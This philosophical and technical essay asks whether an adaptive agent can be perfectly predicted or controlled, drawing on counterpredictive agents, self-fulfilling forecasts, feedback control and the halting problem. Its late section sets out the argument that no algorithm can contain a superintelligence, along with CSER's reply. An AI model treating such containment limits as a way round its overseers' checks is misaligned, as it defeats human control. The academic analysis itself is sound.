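# Can an Adaptive Agent Be Perfectly Predicted and Controlled?

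## What perfect prediction and perfect control of an agent would mean

The question of how far one system can predict and control another that learns and makes its own choices comes up in debates about free will and in the theory of computation, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), control engineering and game theory. People in these fields use "prediction" and "control" in different senses, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

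A player repeatedly chooses between a left door and a right door. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, has a goal for the player's choices and acts on the player to achieve it. Between rounds, the controller can move a prize from one door to the other, change its size, lock a door, or tell the player something. The player sees the result of each choice and may choose differently next time.

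### The player as an adaptive agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing) if their actions affected the world differently. Its worked example is close to the two doors. A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and on the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If someone swaps the odds on the cheese, these two probabilities also swap, and if the mouse finds out, it starts heading left, which makes it an agent under this definition.

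A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe gets wider. A thermostat does not adapt either if someone rewires the heater to cool the room; it keeps switching as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not class the thermostat by itself as an agent. They do class the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently.

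An adaptive agent, then, is a system that chooses between actions and changes how it chooses in response to what it learns. Suppose the player repeats any choice that won the prize and switches after any choice that did not. The player's actions change with experience, but the rule stays the same. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether such a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour an observer has decided to count, a point they take from a 1963 note by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh. Even a player who revises the rule by some fixed method of learning is still following a single unchanging function from past experience to next choice. An observer who knew that function could use it to predict the player's choices, so being adaptive does not by itself make a player unpredictable.

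An agent's ability to adapt can even give a controller a way to influence it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that an agent's plasticity, roughly how far its observations shape its actions, equals the power of its environment to influence it. A controller therefore can't use prizes or messages to influence a player who learns nothing from them.

### Exact actions, probabilities and exclusions

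Perfect prediction means stating in advance, without error, every action the agent will take over a given period. This is hard even when the agent only chooses between two doors, because ten rounds allow 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences and the predictor has to name the one that will happen. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten rounds right in about 35 percent of attempts, and a hundred rounds right about once in 38,000 attempts.

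A predictor can get the probabilities right and still be wrong about many single rounds. If the player secretly rolls a fair die and goes right only on a five or a six, and nobody can foresee the roll, the best possible forecast is "left with probability two-thirds". The controller can do no better than to say "left" every round and be wrong a third of the time.

A predictor might instead only rule out some sequences. The prediction "The player will never go right three times running" leaves 504 of the 1,024 ten-round sequences open and doesn't indicate which of them will occur. But if it is true, it holds without exception, and a controller that only needs to rule out three rights in a row needs no other prediction. The perfect forecast about the die gives exact odds but rules out no sequence. A controller can therefore have exact odds or a firm guarantee without having the other.

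### Why determinism does not settle the matter

If the player's choices follow from the laws of nature, exact prediction may seem possible in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives a working definition of a deterministic world as one where, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way they go afterwards. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated this by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe and could work out the future as easily as the past. In 1982, Karl Popper went further and defined determinism in terms of predictability.

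A deterministic player can still be unpredictable to a controller who is a finite being inside the world. Suppose the player carries a secret number between 0 and 1. In each round the player goes left if the number is below one half and right otherwise, then doubles the number and drops any whole part. Nothing in this procedure is random, but each doubling also doubles any error in the controller's measurement of the starting number. A controller who knows that number to within a millionth can predict about twenty rounds, because 2^20 is about a million, and after that can only guess. Predicting another twenty rounds requires six more decimal places. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to starting conditions chaos, and it limits how far ahead anyone with imperfect measurements can predict the player.

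An agent can also be undetermined yet very easy to predict, like a player who always goes left except for a truly random lapse once in a million rounds. Determinism requires only what *Determinism and Indeterminism*, another encyclopedia entry, calls "unique evolution", which means that the same state always leads to the same sequel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that predictability and determinism have no logical connection for finite agents in the world. Laplace's intelligence also differs from any real controller because it only observes. An embedded predictor, one that is part of the world it predicts, can alter events by revealing its forecast or acting on it.

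Determinism is not control either. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) distinguishes causing something from controlling it by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but cannot steer it after letting go, whereas a pilot can steer a drone while it flies. If determinism is true, the distant past fixed what the player will do in round four, but the past had no goal for round four and cannot correct the player.

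### How much a controller might want to fix

The strictest form of control dictates every action, such as the sequence left, left, right, left. A weaker form keeps behaviour within a permitted range, for instance by preventing three rights in a row, and leaves the player otherwise free. A controller may also care only about the outcome. If it builds the corridors behind both doors to meet in the same hall, the player will arrive there whichever doors they choose, and the controller does not need to predict those choices.

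Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, cover all these cases with one definition. System A controls system B if A can influence B to reach the subset of possible states that A desires. Control is tighter when that subset is smaller. They also borrow control theory's distinction between controlling a system's inner state and controlling its output. A large enough prize may get the player to go through the left door every time, which controls the output, without changing the player's preference for the right door when the prizes are equal.

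Keeping the player within a range may take very little prediction. To stop the player from going right three times in a row, the controller can wait until the player has gone right twice and then lock the right-hand door for one round. Engineers call this closed-loop control, or feedback, in which the controller measures the system's current state and responds to it. Open-loop control ignores the current state. For example, a heater on a timer runs for the same hour every morning however warm the house is, so it works well only if the person who set the timer guessed the weather correctly. A thermostat is closed-loop. It switches the heater on or off by comparing the temperature with the setting, so it needs no weather forecast.

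*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes one thermostat attached to a heater too weak for a blizzard and another that takes a reading only once a year. Both sense, decide and intervene in a loop, but neither keeps the room within two degrees of 20°C, because a regulator needs enough responses to match the disturbances it meets (the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety). With the player, an open-loop controller would set every prize before the first round, while a closed-loop controller would set each prize after seeing the player's previous choice.

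### Two definitions of control

Whether the controller with the two corridors controls the player depends on the definition of control. Under Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room*, which Gentry quotes in *Extended Control Systems*, A controls B when A can "drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states" A prefers. If A wants B in a state that B could be in, but A has no way of putting B there, then to that extent A does not control B.

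Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, that would not come about anyway. Nobody is in control of the sunrise, for example, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. The definition does not mention a thing being controlled. They avoid the wording "someone controls something" because, in their view, it hides the setting of goals and implies an asymmetry that may not exist.

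On this second definition, the controller with the corridors is in control. The controller chose the goal, the player would not have reached the hall without the building work, and the method works every time. On Dennett's definition, the same controller has little control, because the controller cannot make the player go left in round four or right in round five, and both are in the player's normal range of states. A delivery company, one of Chin and colleagues' examples, is in a similar position. It sets routes and promises its drivers a bonus for hitting a target, and the parcels arrive on time, but it does not directly manipulate the drivers and could not put them into whatever state it chose.

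Some cases satisfy only Dennett's definition. As Gentry notes, the "wants" in it need not be human wants, and having a goal-state is enough. The autofocus mechanism in a camera therefore controls the lenses, and the photographer controls the mechanism. For Chin and colleagues, a thermostat does not set and achieve its own goals, because a person outside it sets the goal. A machine that steered the player flawlessly through a fixed list of lefts and rights, and could never revise the list, would control the player in Dennett's sense but would not be in control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

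The two definitions also set different standards of success. Chin and colleagues let context determine what "reliably" means, and mention equipment that must stay within its operating conditions 95 percent of the time. Perfect control is the extreme case of Dennett's relation, in which the controller can bring the agent into any state it chooses from the agent's possible range, every time. A run of luck would not qualify. The philosopher Josh Shepherd, whose account Gentry adapts, treats control as a matter of degree and requires that success hold up across a large and well-chosen set of other circumstances. So two people can look at the same doors and corridors and disagree about whether the controller has succeeded, only because one takes the target to be the player and the other takes it to be the outcome.

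### A free player and an autonomous one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), an agent is one who acts, and to act one must initiate the action oneself. Here, a player is free in a minimal sense if neither door is locked, the player does the choosing, and the choice depends on the player's own aims and on what the player has learned. Determinists and their opponents can agree that such players exist, but they disagree about whether this is all the freedom worth having.

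Autonomy is more demanding, since it means governing one's conduct by one's own reasons. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as the ability to generate control inputs without outside intervention under a fixed design, and agency as the authority to alter that design while the system is running. A system can therefore be fully autonomous and have no agency. Dennett (2018), in *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness*, equates autonomy with self-control and finds simple forms of it in bacteria, oak trees and ants.

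Accounts of personal autonomy require more than this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them into four families. Imagine a player who goes left every time out of a craving for the prize. Coherentists hold that the player is self-governing as long as the craving fits the player's own point of view, even if it is irresistible. A second group holds that the player must also be able to recognise and act on good reasons for going right. A third requires that the player be able to evaluate the craving in the light of other desires and beliefs, including false beliefs, and adjust it. Incompatibilists consider all these conditions insufficient, because they think the player does not govern a choice that is fully explained by causes outside the player's control. Nearly everyone agrees that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why, so they also disagree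 about whether a controller who merely keeps moving the prize threatens it in the same way.

### Three questions and five positions

Can anyone perfectly predict a player who learns and chooses? What happens to control when the player does something the controller's model leaves out? Does successful control take away the player's autonomy?

Five positions bear on these questions:

- An agent can defeat any prediction it learns of, because a counterpredictive agent, one that does the opposite of whatever it hears about itself, will make the announced forecast false.
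- Computation rules out complete foresight, because no general procedure can work out in advance what every possible agent will do, even if it keeps its forecasts secret.
- Feedback can control what it cannot predict, because a controller that measures and corrects can hold behaviour to a goal without knowing the next move.
- Complete control destroys autonomy, because an agent whose every state is at another's disposal no longer governs itself.
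- A controlled agent can still act freely, because what matters is whether its choices come from its own reasons, and a choice can do so even when someone else foresaw it and arranged for it.

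## The view that an agent can defeat any prediction it learns of

The argument for this view starts from a puzzle called the paradox of predictability. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will come on, the box turns on the other one. Suppose that Laplace's intelligence, which knows the past and the laws of nature, has to enter a prediction. In a deterministic world the past and the laws fix which light comes on, so the intelligence ought to get it right. But any prediction it enters will be wrong, because the box responds by turning on the other light.

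Such a box is easy to build, or to simulate in a few lines of code. It learns nothing, so it isn't an adaptive agent. Rummens and Cuypers point out in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009) that the puzzle therefore doesn't depend on free will or on anything special about minds. A person can also behave like the box on purpose, as when a player hears "you will go left" and goes right.

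### Why no announced prediction comes true

Rummens and Cuypers express the puzzle as equations. Let P be the announced prediction and A the action that follows, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The prediction is correct if P = A. The box is designed so that A = 1 − P. A correct prediction would therefore have to satisfy P = 1 − P, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

More generally, an agent that hears a prediction has a response function f, which gives the action that follows each possible announcement. An announcement comes true only if P = f(P), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. With two actions there are four possible response functions:

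| What the agent does | After "red" | After "green" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows red | red | red | "red" |
| Always shows green | green | green | "green" |
| Does what it hears | red | green | both |
| Does the opposite | green | red | neither |

Only the contrary agent defeats every announcement. Rummens and Cuypers expect that the equation will generally have no solution when the action depends on the announcement, but a count of the possible response functions doesn't support this. With ten possible actions there are ten billion response functions, and only about 35 percent of them have no fixed point, and therefore no solution. Real agents don't pick their responses at random, so the count is weak evidence of how people behave, but it does show that an agent can hear a prediction, react to it and still fulfil it.

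The missing fixed point is compatible with determinism. If the predictor's rule is to announce "red" whenever it can find no consistent answer, it will announce "red" and the box will show green. Anyone, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand. But the predictor can't use this knowledge to make its announcement correct, because if it announced "green" instead, the box would show red.

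Rummens and Cuypers explain this by contrasting an embedded predictor with an external one, which watches the universe from outside. An external predictor makes a separate prediction that is not an event in the universe, so it can set that prediction equal to A. An embedded predictor's only prediction is P. Because the past fixes P and A separately, they may or may not be equal.

Embedded predictors often succeed anyway, because many of their predictions have almost no effect on the thing predicted. An astronomer's calculations exert some gravitational pull on Jupiter, but far too little to matter. Complete separation would require what Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let information out of the predicted system but no influence back in. Rummens and Cuypers hold that no such membrane can physically exist.

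### From Popper to Scriven

Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, a predicting machine could not fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. The first two are that a machine can't describe its own describing and that it can't hold enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness results, which show that certain mathematical questions can't be answered within a given formal system. One such question is whether the machine's own information is consistent, and Popper argued that the machine couldn't predict whether it would later be able to answer it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that responded to every mathematical question with a perfectly predictable error message. None of the three arguments involves an agent that sets out to prove the predictor wrong.

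The neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied the idea to human choice in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, crediting Popper with the basic logical point. He imagines a person about to choose between porridge and prunes. An observer who knows every detail of the person's brain calculates that the person will choose porridge and hands over the prediction. Reading it changes the brain, so the brain is no longer in the state the observer calculated from. If the observer allows for the effect of the prediction, the prediction may change, which changes its effect, and so on without end. But reading a prediction of a sneeze doesn't stop the sneeze if it is far enough along. MacKay proposes using this difference to separate voluntary acts from involuntary ones.

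The prediction can still be true despite the changed brain state. MacKay allows that the person may read "porridge" and have porridge. His argument shows that the choice depends on the announcement, but the paradox requires the person to do the opposite of what is announced. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear, which fits MacKay's breakfast example better than the box does. MacKay later held that a prediction counts as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers reject this because it would mean that the truth about a future choice could not depend on events that help cause the choice.

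The contrary agent comes from Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). Scriven began with public forecasts that defeat themselves, as when a pollster's forecast that one candidate will win affects how people vote, and forecasts that fulfil themselves, as when a president announces that there will be a depression. A prediction can have either effect without being published. An insurance agent who reads a driver's record and rejects an application for collision cover reveals a prediction without stating it, and the driver may then take more care. A controller has the same problem whenever its actions reveal what it expects.

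Scriven calls an agent contrapredictive if it values proving the predictor wrong more than the largest difference between its options. Suppose the left door gives the player 10 points, the right door gives 8, and the player values defeating a prediction at 5 points. After hearing "left", the player gets 10 for going left and 8 + 5 = 13 for going right. After hearing "right", the player gets 10 + 5 = 15 for going left and 8 for going right. Both predictions fail. But a controller can make a prediction come true if it can raise the predicted door's prize enough to outweigh the value of defeating the prediction. If it raises the left-hand prize to 20, a player who hears "left" gets 20 for going left and still only 13 for going right.

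One objection to Scriven is that a predictor who knew everything would announce the one prediction the agent couldn't defy. Scriven answers with an experiment in which someone repeatedly guesses aloud whether he will turn left or right, and he turns the other way each time. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that the all-knowing predictor would have made.

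### An agent that works out the prediction for itself

Scriven then argued that keeping the prediction secret doesn't protect it if the agent knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out what follows from it before choosing. Suppose the information is true and implies that the agent will go left. The agent reaches the same conclusion and goes right, which contradicts the supposition. So the information either contains something false or implies nothing about the choice, and in both cases the predictor can't use it to predict correctly.

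In 1966, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this proof relies on a premise Scriven never stated, that the predictor and the agent can both finish calculating. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that it ran out of time. The agent also has to finish, or it never learns which prediction to defy. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so how much work each must do depends on how much the other does.

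A predictor and an agent trying to avoid prediction may not both be able to finish their calculations. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other carries out. If the predictor has 1,001 steps and the agent has 1,000, the predictor finishes, the agent doesn't, and the prediction comes true. If the agent has 1,002 instead, the agent finishes and the predictor has to guess. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. With different workloads, both might finish. If each needed 100 steps plus half of the other's total, 200 steps apiece would be enough. Scriven's proof requires workloads that let both finish, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that a predictor and such an agent ever have them.

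They say Scriven's variant shows only that for any predictor there could be an agent it can't predict. For any agent with limited computing power, there could also be a predictor that predicts it. Neither claim implies that there is a single agent no possible predictor could predict, which is what Scriven wanted. Giving the agent unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor can then also calculate for as long as it needs. If they can't both finish, neither ever stops, and the agent never chooses a door.

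Rummens and Cuypers answer that the predictor should have to reveal its prediction by a deadline set some definite time before the action. The agent can then use the remaining time to do the opposite, and extra computing speed doesn't help the predictor. This is a good answer for announced predictions, because the agent doesn't have to compute them. It doesn't work for the silent variant, in which the agent has to reproduce the prediction itself and may still be too slow. Rummens and Cuypers also find an error in Scriven's proof. In a deterministic world, complete information does imply what the agent will do, and an external observer could draw that conclusion. The embedded predictor can't draw it and have it come true, but this doesn't show that the information is false or incomplete.

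Whether a silent prediction succeeds therefore depends on the resources of the controller and the agent. The controller can succeed if it has much more computing power than the agent, or if it has information that the agent doesn't know about. Scriven concedes that such information can give a predictor the advantage, and advises saving it for an occasion when the gain is very large, because using the information reveals that the predictor has it.

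### Why no predictor inside the world has the whole picture

It remains puzzling that Laplace's intelligence could know everything and still fail to predict what an agent will do. Ismael's solution is that nothing inside the world can know everything the intelligence would need to know.

If a predictor had information that fixed which light will come on, its announcement would carry information about the future into the box's past, and the box would use it to change that future. Stories about time travel have the same structure. The philosopher John Earman imagined a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past and does so unless it has already detected the probe's arrival, so it fires the probe only if it doesn't fire it. Such stories avoid contradiction only if an accident, such as a jammed gun or a slip on a banana peel, intervenes every time. Ordinary deterministic physics doesn't require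 such accidents, so Ismael infers that it must already prevent the predictor from having the information.

In Newton's physics, even a list of everything that has happened so far doesn't determine what happens next, because the list doesn't rule out another object that could exert a force on the box. The list determines the future only when combined with the fact that it is total, meaning that nothing else exists. A predictor could collect facts about particular places forever without learning from them that its collection is complete.

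Relativity makes the gap easier to see. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be affected only by what lies in its past light cone, the set of places and times from which a signal could have reached it. Suppose the predictor sits beside the box and announces its prediction at noon, and the box lights up one second later. By noon, the predictor can have heard about anything that happened at eleven o'clock within 3,600 light-seconds. But a signal that left at eleven from up to 3,601 light-seconds away can reach the box before it lights up. The difference is a shell one light-second thick, or about 300,000 kilometres, and the predictor can't know by noon what happened there at eleven. Choosing an earlier starting time makes the shell larger but no thinner, so the gap remains.

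A complete slice through the box's past light cone fixes which light comes on, so determinism holds. But no predictor can have all the information in that slice before the event. Ismael adds that the missing information is not just about things that have already happened. Relativity gives no objective time order to events that no signal can connect, and for some moving observers the events in the shell happen after the prediction.

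The other half of the solution concerns the prediction itself. The past affects the light only through the announcement, so to calculate which light will come on, the predictor must first know what it will announce, which is what the calculation was supposed to determine. Ismael compares this with asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whatever it displays will be wrong. But a bystander who sees someone else enter "red" can confidently predict green.

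This second half matters more for the question of control. Every prediction leaves out the shell, including predictions of eclipses, but the omission hardly ever makes one wrong. It explains why an embedded predictor can't be completely certain of anything in the future, but not why the box defeats its predictor every time. The causal role of the announcement explains that.

### Whether the paradox tells us what laws are

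In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst objected that a predictor doesn't need to know the missing facts, because it could guess them. It might correctly guess that its list of facts is complete. If it also has the right laws and calculates correctly, its prediction should come true, but the box will falsify it. Dorst also describes a universe with clearly marked edges that works like the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. An inhabitant might explore the whole grid and work out its complete state at some past moment. Neither missing facts nor light cones would then explain why the prediction fails.

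Dorst's own explanation depends on what laws of nature are. On the view called Humeanism, laws are summaries of everything that ever happens, including what has yet to happen. Dorst compares them to a melody, which depends on all its notes but doesn't produce them. On rival views, the laws already exist and govern what comes next. If laws are summaries, they summarise both the prediction entered into the box and the box's reply. The predictor's guess about the laws therefore becomes part of what the laws summarise, and the box can be rigged so that the guess is wrong.

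Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, since otherwise the complete summary would already be there to guess. That view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity. Dorst also grants that nobody has to look for an explanation. Alan Turing used a similar contrary machine to prove that no program can solve the halting problem, and computer scientists didn't ask for a deeper reason.

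The standing rule to announce "red" also suggests a simpler explanation. A predictor with that rule can have the right laws and facts and correctly conclude that the light will be green, but it can't announce this conclusion without making it false. A predictor built to announce whatever it concludes can't reach the correct conclusion, because no announcement would be correct. In both cases the missing fixed point explains the failure, and the predictor's guess about the laws may be right.

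Philosophers also disagree about how much the paradox proves. Takács argues that it refutes scientific determinism by showing that an all-knowing predictor is impossible. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that it has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable, and shows only that one can't predict something while acting to falsify the prediction. Part of the dispute is over what determinism means. The box is a counterexample to determinism as Popper defined it, which holds that someone inside the world could predict everything, but not to the view that the past and the laws fix the future. Syrakos's more modest conclusion still matters for control, because a controller that announces its predictions to a contrary agent is doing what Syrakos says can't succeed.

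### Predictions the agent never hears

The simplest reply to the paradox is that a predictor can keep its prediction secret. The controller can write "left" on a card, seal it in an envelope and open it after the player has chosen. MacKay agrees that if the brain were deterministic, an observer with complete information could predict a person's choice between porridge and prunes, provided the prediction had no effect on that person. Only Scriven's variant, in which the prediction is not disclosed, challenges this reply, and it works only if the agent can match the predictor's information and calculations.

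A controller can't always hide its predictions, because it has to act on the agent. If it locks the right-hand door before round four, the player may infer that it expected them to go right. But it can choose actions that reveal little about its prediction, or actions that work whatever the player infers, such as making both corridors lead to the same hall.

The box shows how different prediction is from control. A controller who wants the green light enters "red", and one who wants the red light enters "green". Every announced prediction is false, but the controller always gets the colour they want. By Dennett's definition, this control is perfect. So an agent can defeat every prediction it hears and still be completely under control, if it reliably does the opposite of what is predicted and the controller is willing to announce false predictions.

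### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

An announced forecast can also come true when people's response changes gradually with the forecast. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, in a separate paper, the social scientist Herbert Simon used this fact to defend public forecasts of group behaviour. Suppose a pollster announces that a share p of voters will vote yes in a referendum, and the announcement leads some people to change their votes. If the share who then vote yes is 0.7 − 0.4p, each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the yes vote by 0.4 points, perhaps because yes supporters relax. A forecast of 50% would come true, since 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

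Suppose that when a pollster announces that a share p of voters will vote yes, the share who do is 0.7 − 0.4p. If the pollster announces 0.7, then 0.42 will vote yes. If the pollster anticipates this and announces 0.42 instead, 0.532 will. Only a forecast of 0.5 comes true, because it is the solution to p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

MacKay's endless regress does not prevent a true forecast in this case. The pollster who keeps allowing for the effect of the last forecast goes from 0.7 to 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and 0.505, and each forecast is closer to 0.5 than the one before. A true forecast can exist even where the regress never settles. If the actual share were 1 − p, the same procedure would alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, but a forecast of 0.5 would still be true. The same formula makes the box unpredictable, because the formula's fixed point lies halfway between red and green and the box can only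 show one or the other.

The general result requires only that the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If the forecast is 0, the actual share can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, it can't be higher. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the actual share minus the forecast goes from zero or above to zero or below, so it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast comes true. In a real electorate, shares move in steps of one vote, so the forecast may be off by a tiny fraction.

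Scriven thought that a contrary agent could defeat forecasts of frequencies just as easily. If the predictor says that the agent will choose a certain way r percent of the time, the agent can do so 100 − r percent of the time. But when r is 50, so is 100 − r, and the forecast comes true. To defeat every such forecast, the agent would have to change its frequency abruptly at some point as the forecast varies. For instance, it could always go right when the forecast for right is 50 percent or less, and never go right when the forecast is higher. A correct forecast of 50 percent still falls short of perfect prediction, because it leaves open which door the agent will choose in any particular round.

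Scriven's better objection to Simon is that in real elections the vote may jump as the forecast changes, especially at 50 percent, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent if the forecast put them below half, but 5 percent of voters would desert them if it showed them winning or tied. Every forecast below 50 then produces 52, and every forecast of 50 or more produces 47, so no forecast comes true. If the candidate started with 56 percent, the deserters would be too few to change the winner, and a forecast of 51 would be exactly right. Whether a true public forecast is possible can therefore depend on how close the race is.

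The pollster also has to know how voters will respond. Scriven points out that Simon's forecaster knows how people would have voted without a forecast and how the forecast changes their votes, while the voters know neither. A voter who could afford a private poll could learn both and try to spoil the forecast.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

Some response functions have several fixed points. Suppose a forecaster announces that a share p of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings, and the share who then do so is 3p² − 2p³. A forecast of 20 percent leads about 10 percent to withdraw, because it reassures people, and a forecast of 80 percent leads about 90 percent to withdraw, because it alarms them. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent come true exactly.

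Accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one of these to another. Ismael makes the same point with an oracle that has to say what answer it is about to display. Any answer is correct, so the oracle can choose the one whose effects it likes best. Ismael thinks people's own decisions work this way, since whatever someone decides to do is automatically what they decide. In the bank example, the forecaster decides for other people. Announcing that nobody will withdraw keeps the bank open, and announcing that everybody will withdraw closes it. In either case the forecaster predicts correctly and also controls the outcome.

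A truthful forecaster's control is limited to the fixed points. In the referendum, a truthful pollster can produce only one result, a yes share of 0.5. A pollster willing to be wrong can produce any share from 0.3 to 0.7, for example by announcing 0.25 to get 0.6. At the bank, a truthful forecaster can choose among three outcomes, while an untruthful one can produce any share of withdrawals. This extra control lasts only while people keep responding to forecasts in the same way, and adaptive agents who notice that the forecasts are false may stop believing them.

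## The view that computation rules out complete foresight

A controller that keeps its forecasts secret avoids the paradox of predictability, because the agent never learns which forecast to defy. But secrecy doesn't get around results from the theory of computation showing that no single method can predict what every possible agent will do, even with the agent's complete program, unlimited memory and no deadline.

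### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, and one that keeps adding one to a number never does. The halting problem asks for a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program will halt. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a proof that comes down to three steps:

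1. Suppose someone has written a program D that solves the halting problem.
2. Use D to write a contrary program G. G takes the text of any program and runs D to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. If D's output is "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If D's output is "runs forever", G stops.
3. Give G its own text. If D's output is "halts", G runs forever, and if D's output is "runs forever", G halts. D is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

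G works like the box with the red and green lights, except that it computes the prediction itself, as the agent does in Scriven's silent variant. Lewis and Richardson's objection to that variant fails here because we assume D always finishes, so G can wait for its answer. A real checker might run forever on G without producing an answer, in which case there is no contradiction. So every checker gives either a wrong answer or no answer about some program.

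Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks each even number greater than 2 and acts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it will ever act means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproven when Pérez-Acle wrote, although nobody had found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

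Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. For any such property, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is a property of behaviour if any two programs that do the same things either both have it or both lack it. "Sometimes outputs 'left'" is a non-trivial property of behaviour. "Either halts or doesn't" is trivial, because every program has it. "Is under a hundred lines long" is a property of a program's text, and anyone can check it by counting the lines.

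To see why the theorem holds, suppose a procedure could decide, for every program, whether it sometimes outputs "left". For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M silently and then outputs "left". The new program outputs "left" exactly when M halts, so the procedure would also solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties, but if a program that does nothing already has the property, the new program should end by doing something that removes it.

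If the player is a program, the controller has no general method for working out from the code whether the player will ever go right three times in a row. But it can predict ten rounds by running a copy of the player, as long as it knows what the player will see and the player always reaches a choice.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to whether a program will ever harm people. The paper describes a hypothetical containment system with two parts, Harm and Control. Harm takes a program and its input and determines whether running the program would harm humans. Control blocks the program if Harm outputs "true" and lets it run otherwise.

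The proof that no Harm can work for every program uses a program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm takes a program T, runs it to the end, and then runs a routine that harms humans. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts. If a Harm worked for every program, we could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts without running either program. No method can do this for every T, so no such Harm can exist.

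Alfonseca and colleagues then consider superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They assume that it could simulate every possible program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it would have at least one harmful routine. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general, and that even at best, people would have to accept a small but nonzero error rate.

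*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues extend their result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate every program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

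Even if a machine runs arbitrary programs, it can sometimes be predicted not to do harm. Suppose a web server runs any script that visitors send it. Nobody has a general method for telling which scripts will finish, but if no script has access to the lock on a door, no script will unlock it. HaltHarm is dangerous only because its last line can do harm. The containment argument therefore applies most strongly to a machine that can both run any program and act directly on the results.

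### Learning a pattern from past choices

A controller often doesn't have the player's program and has to predict from the player's past choices. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that this kind of prediction also has a limit, as part of his criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for learning from experience. As Sterkenburg (2026) restates the result in *Solomonoff Induction*, no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern, meaning any sequence that some program could produce.

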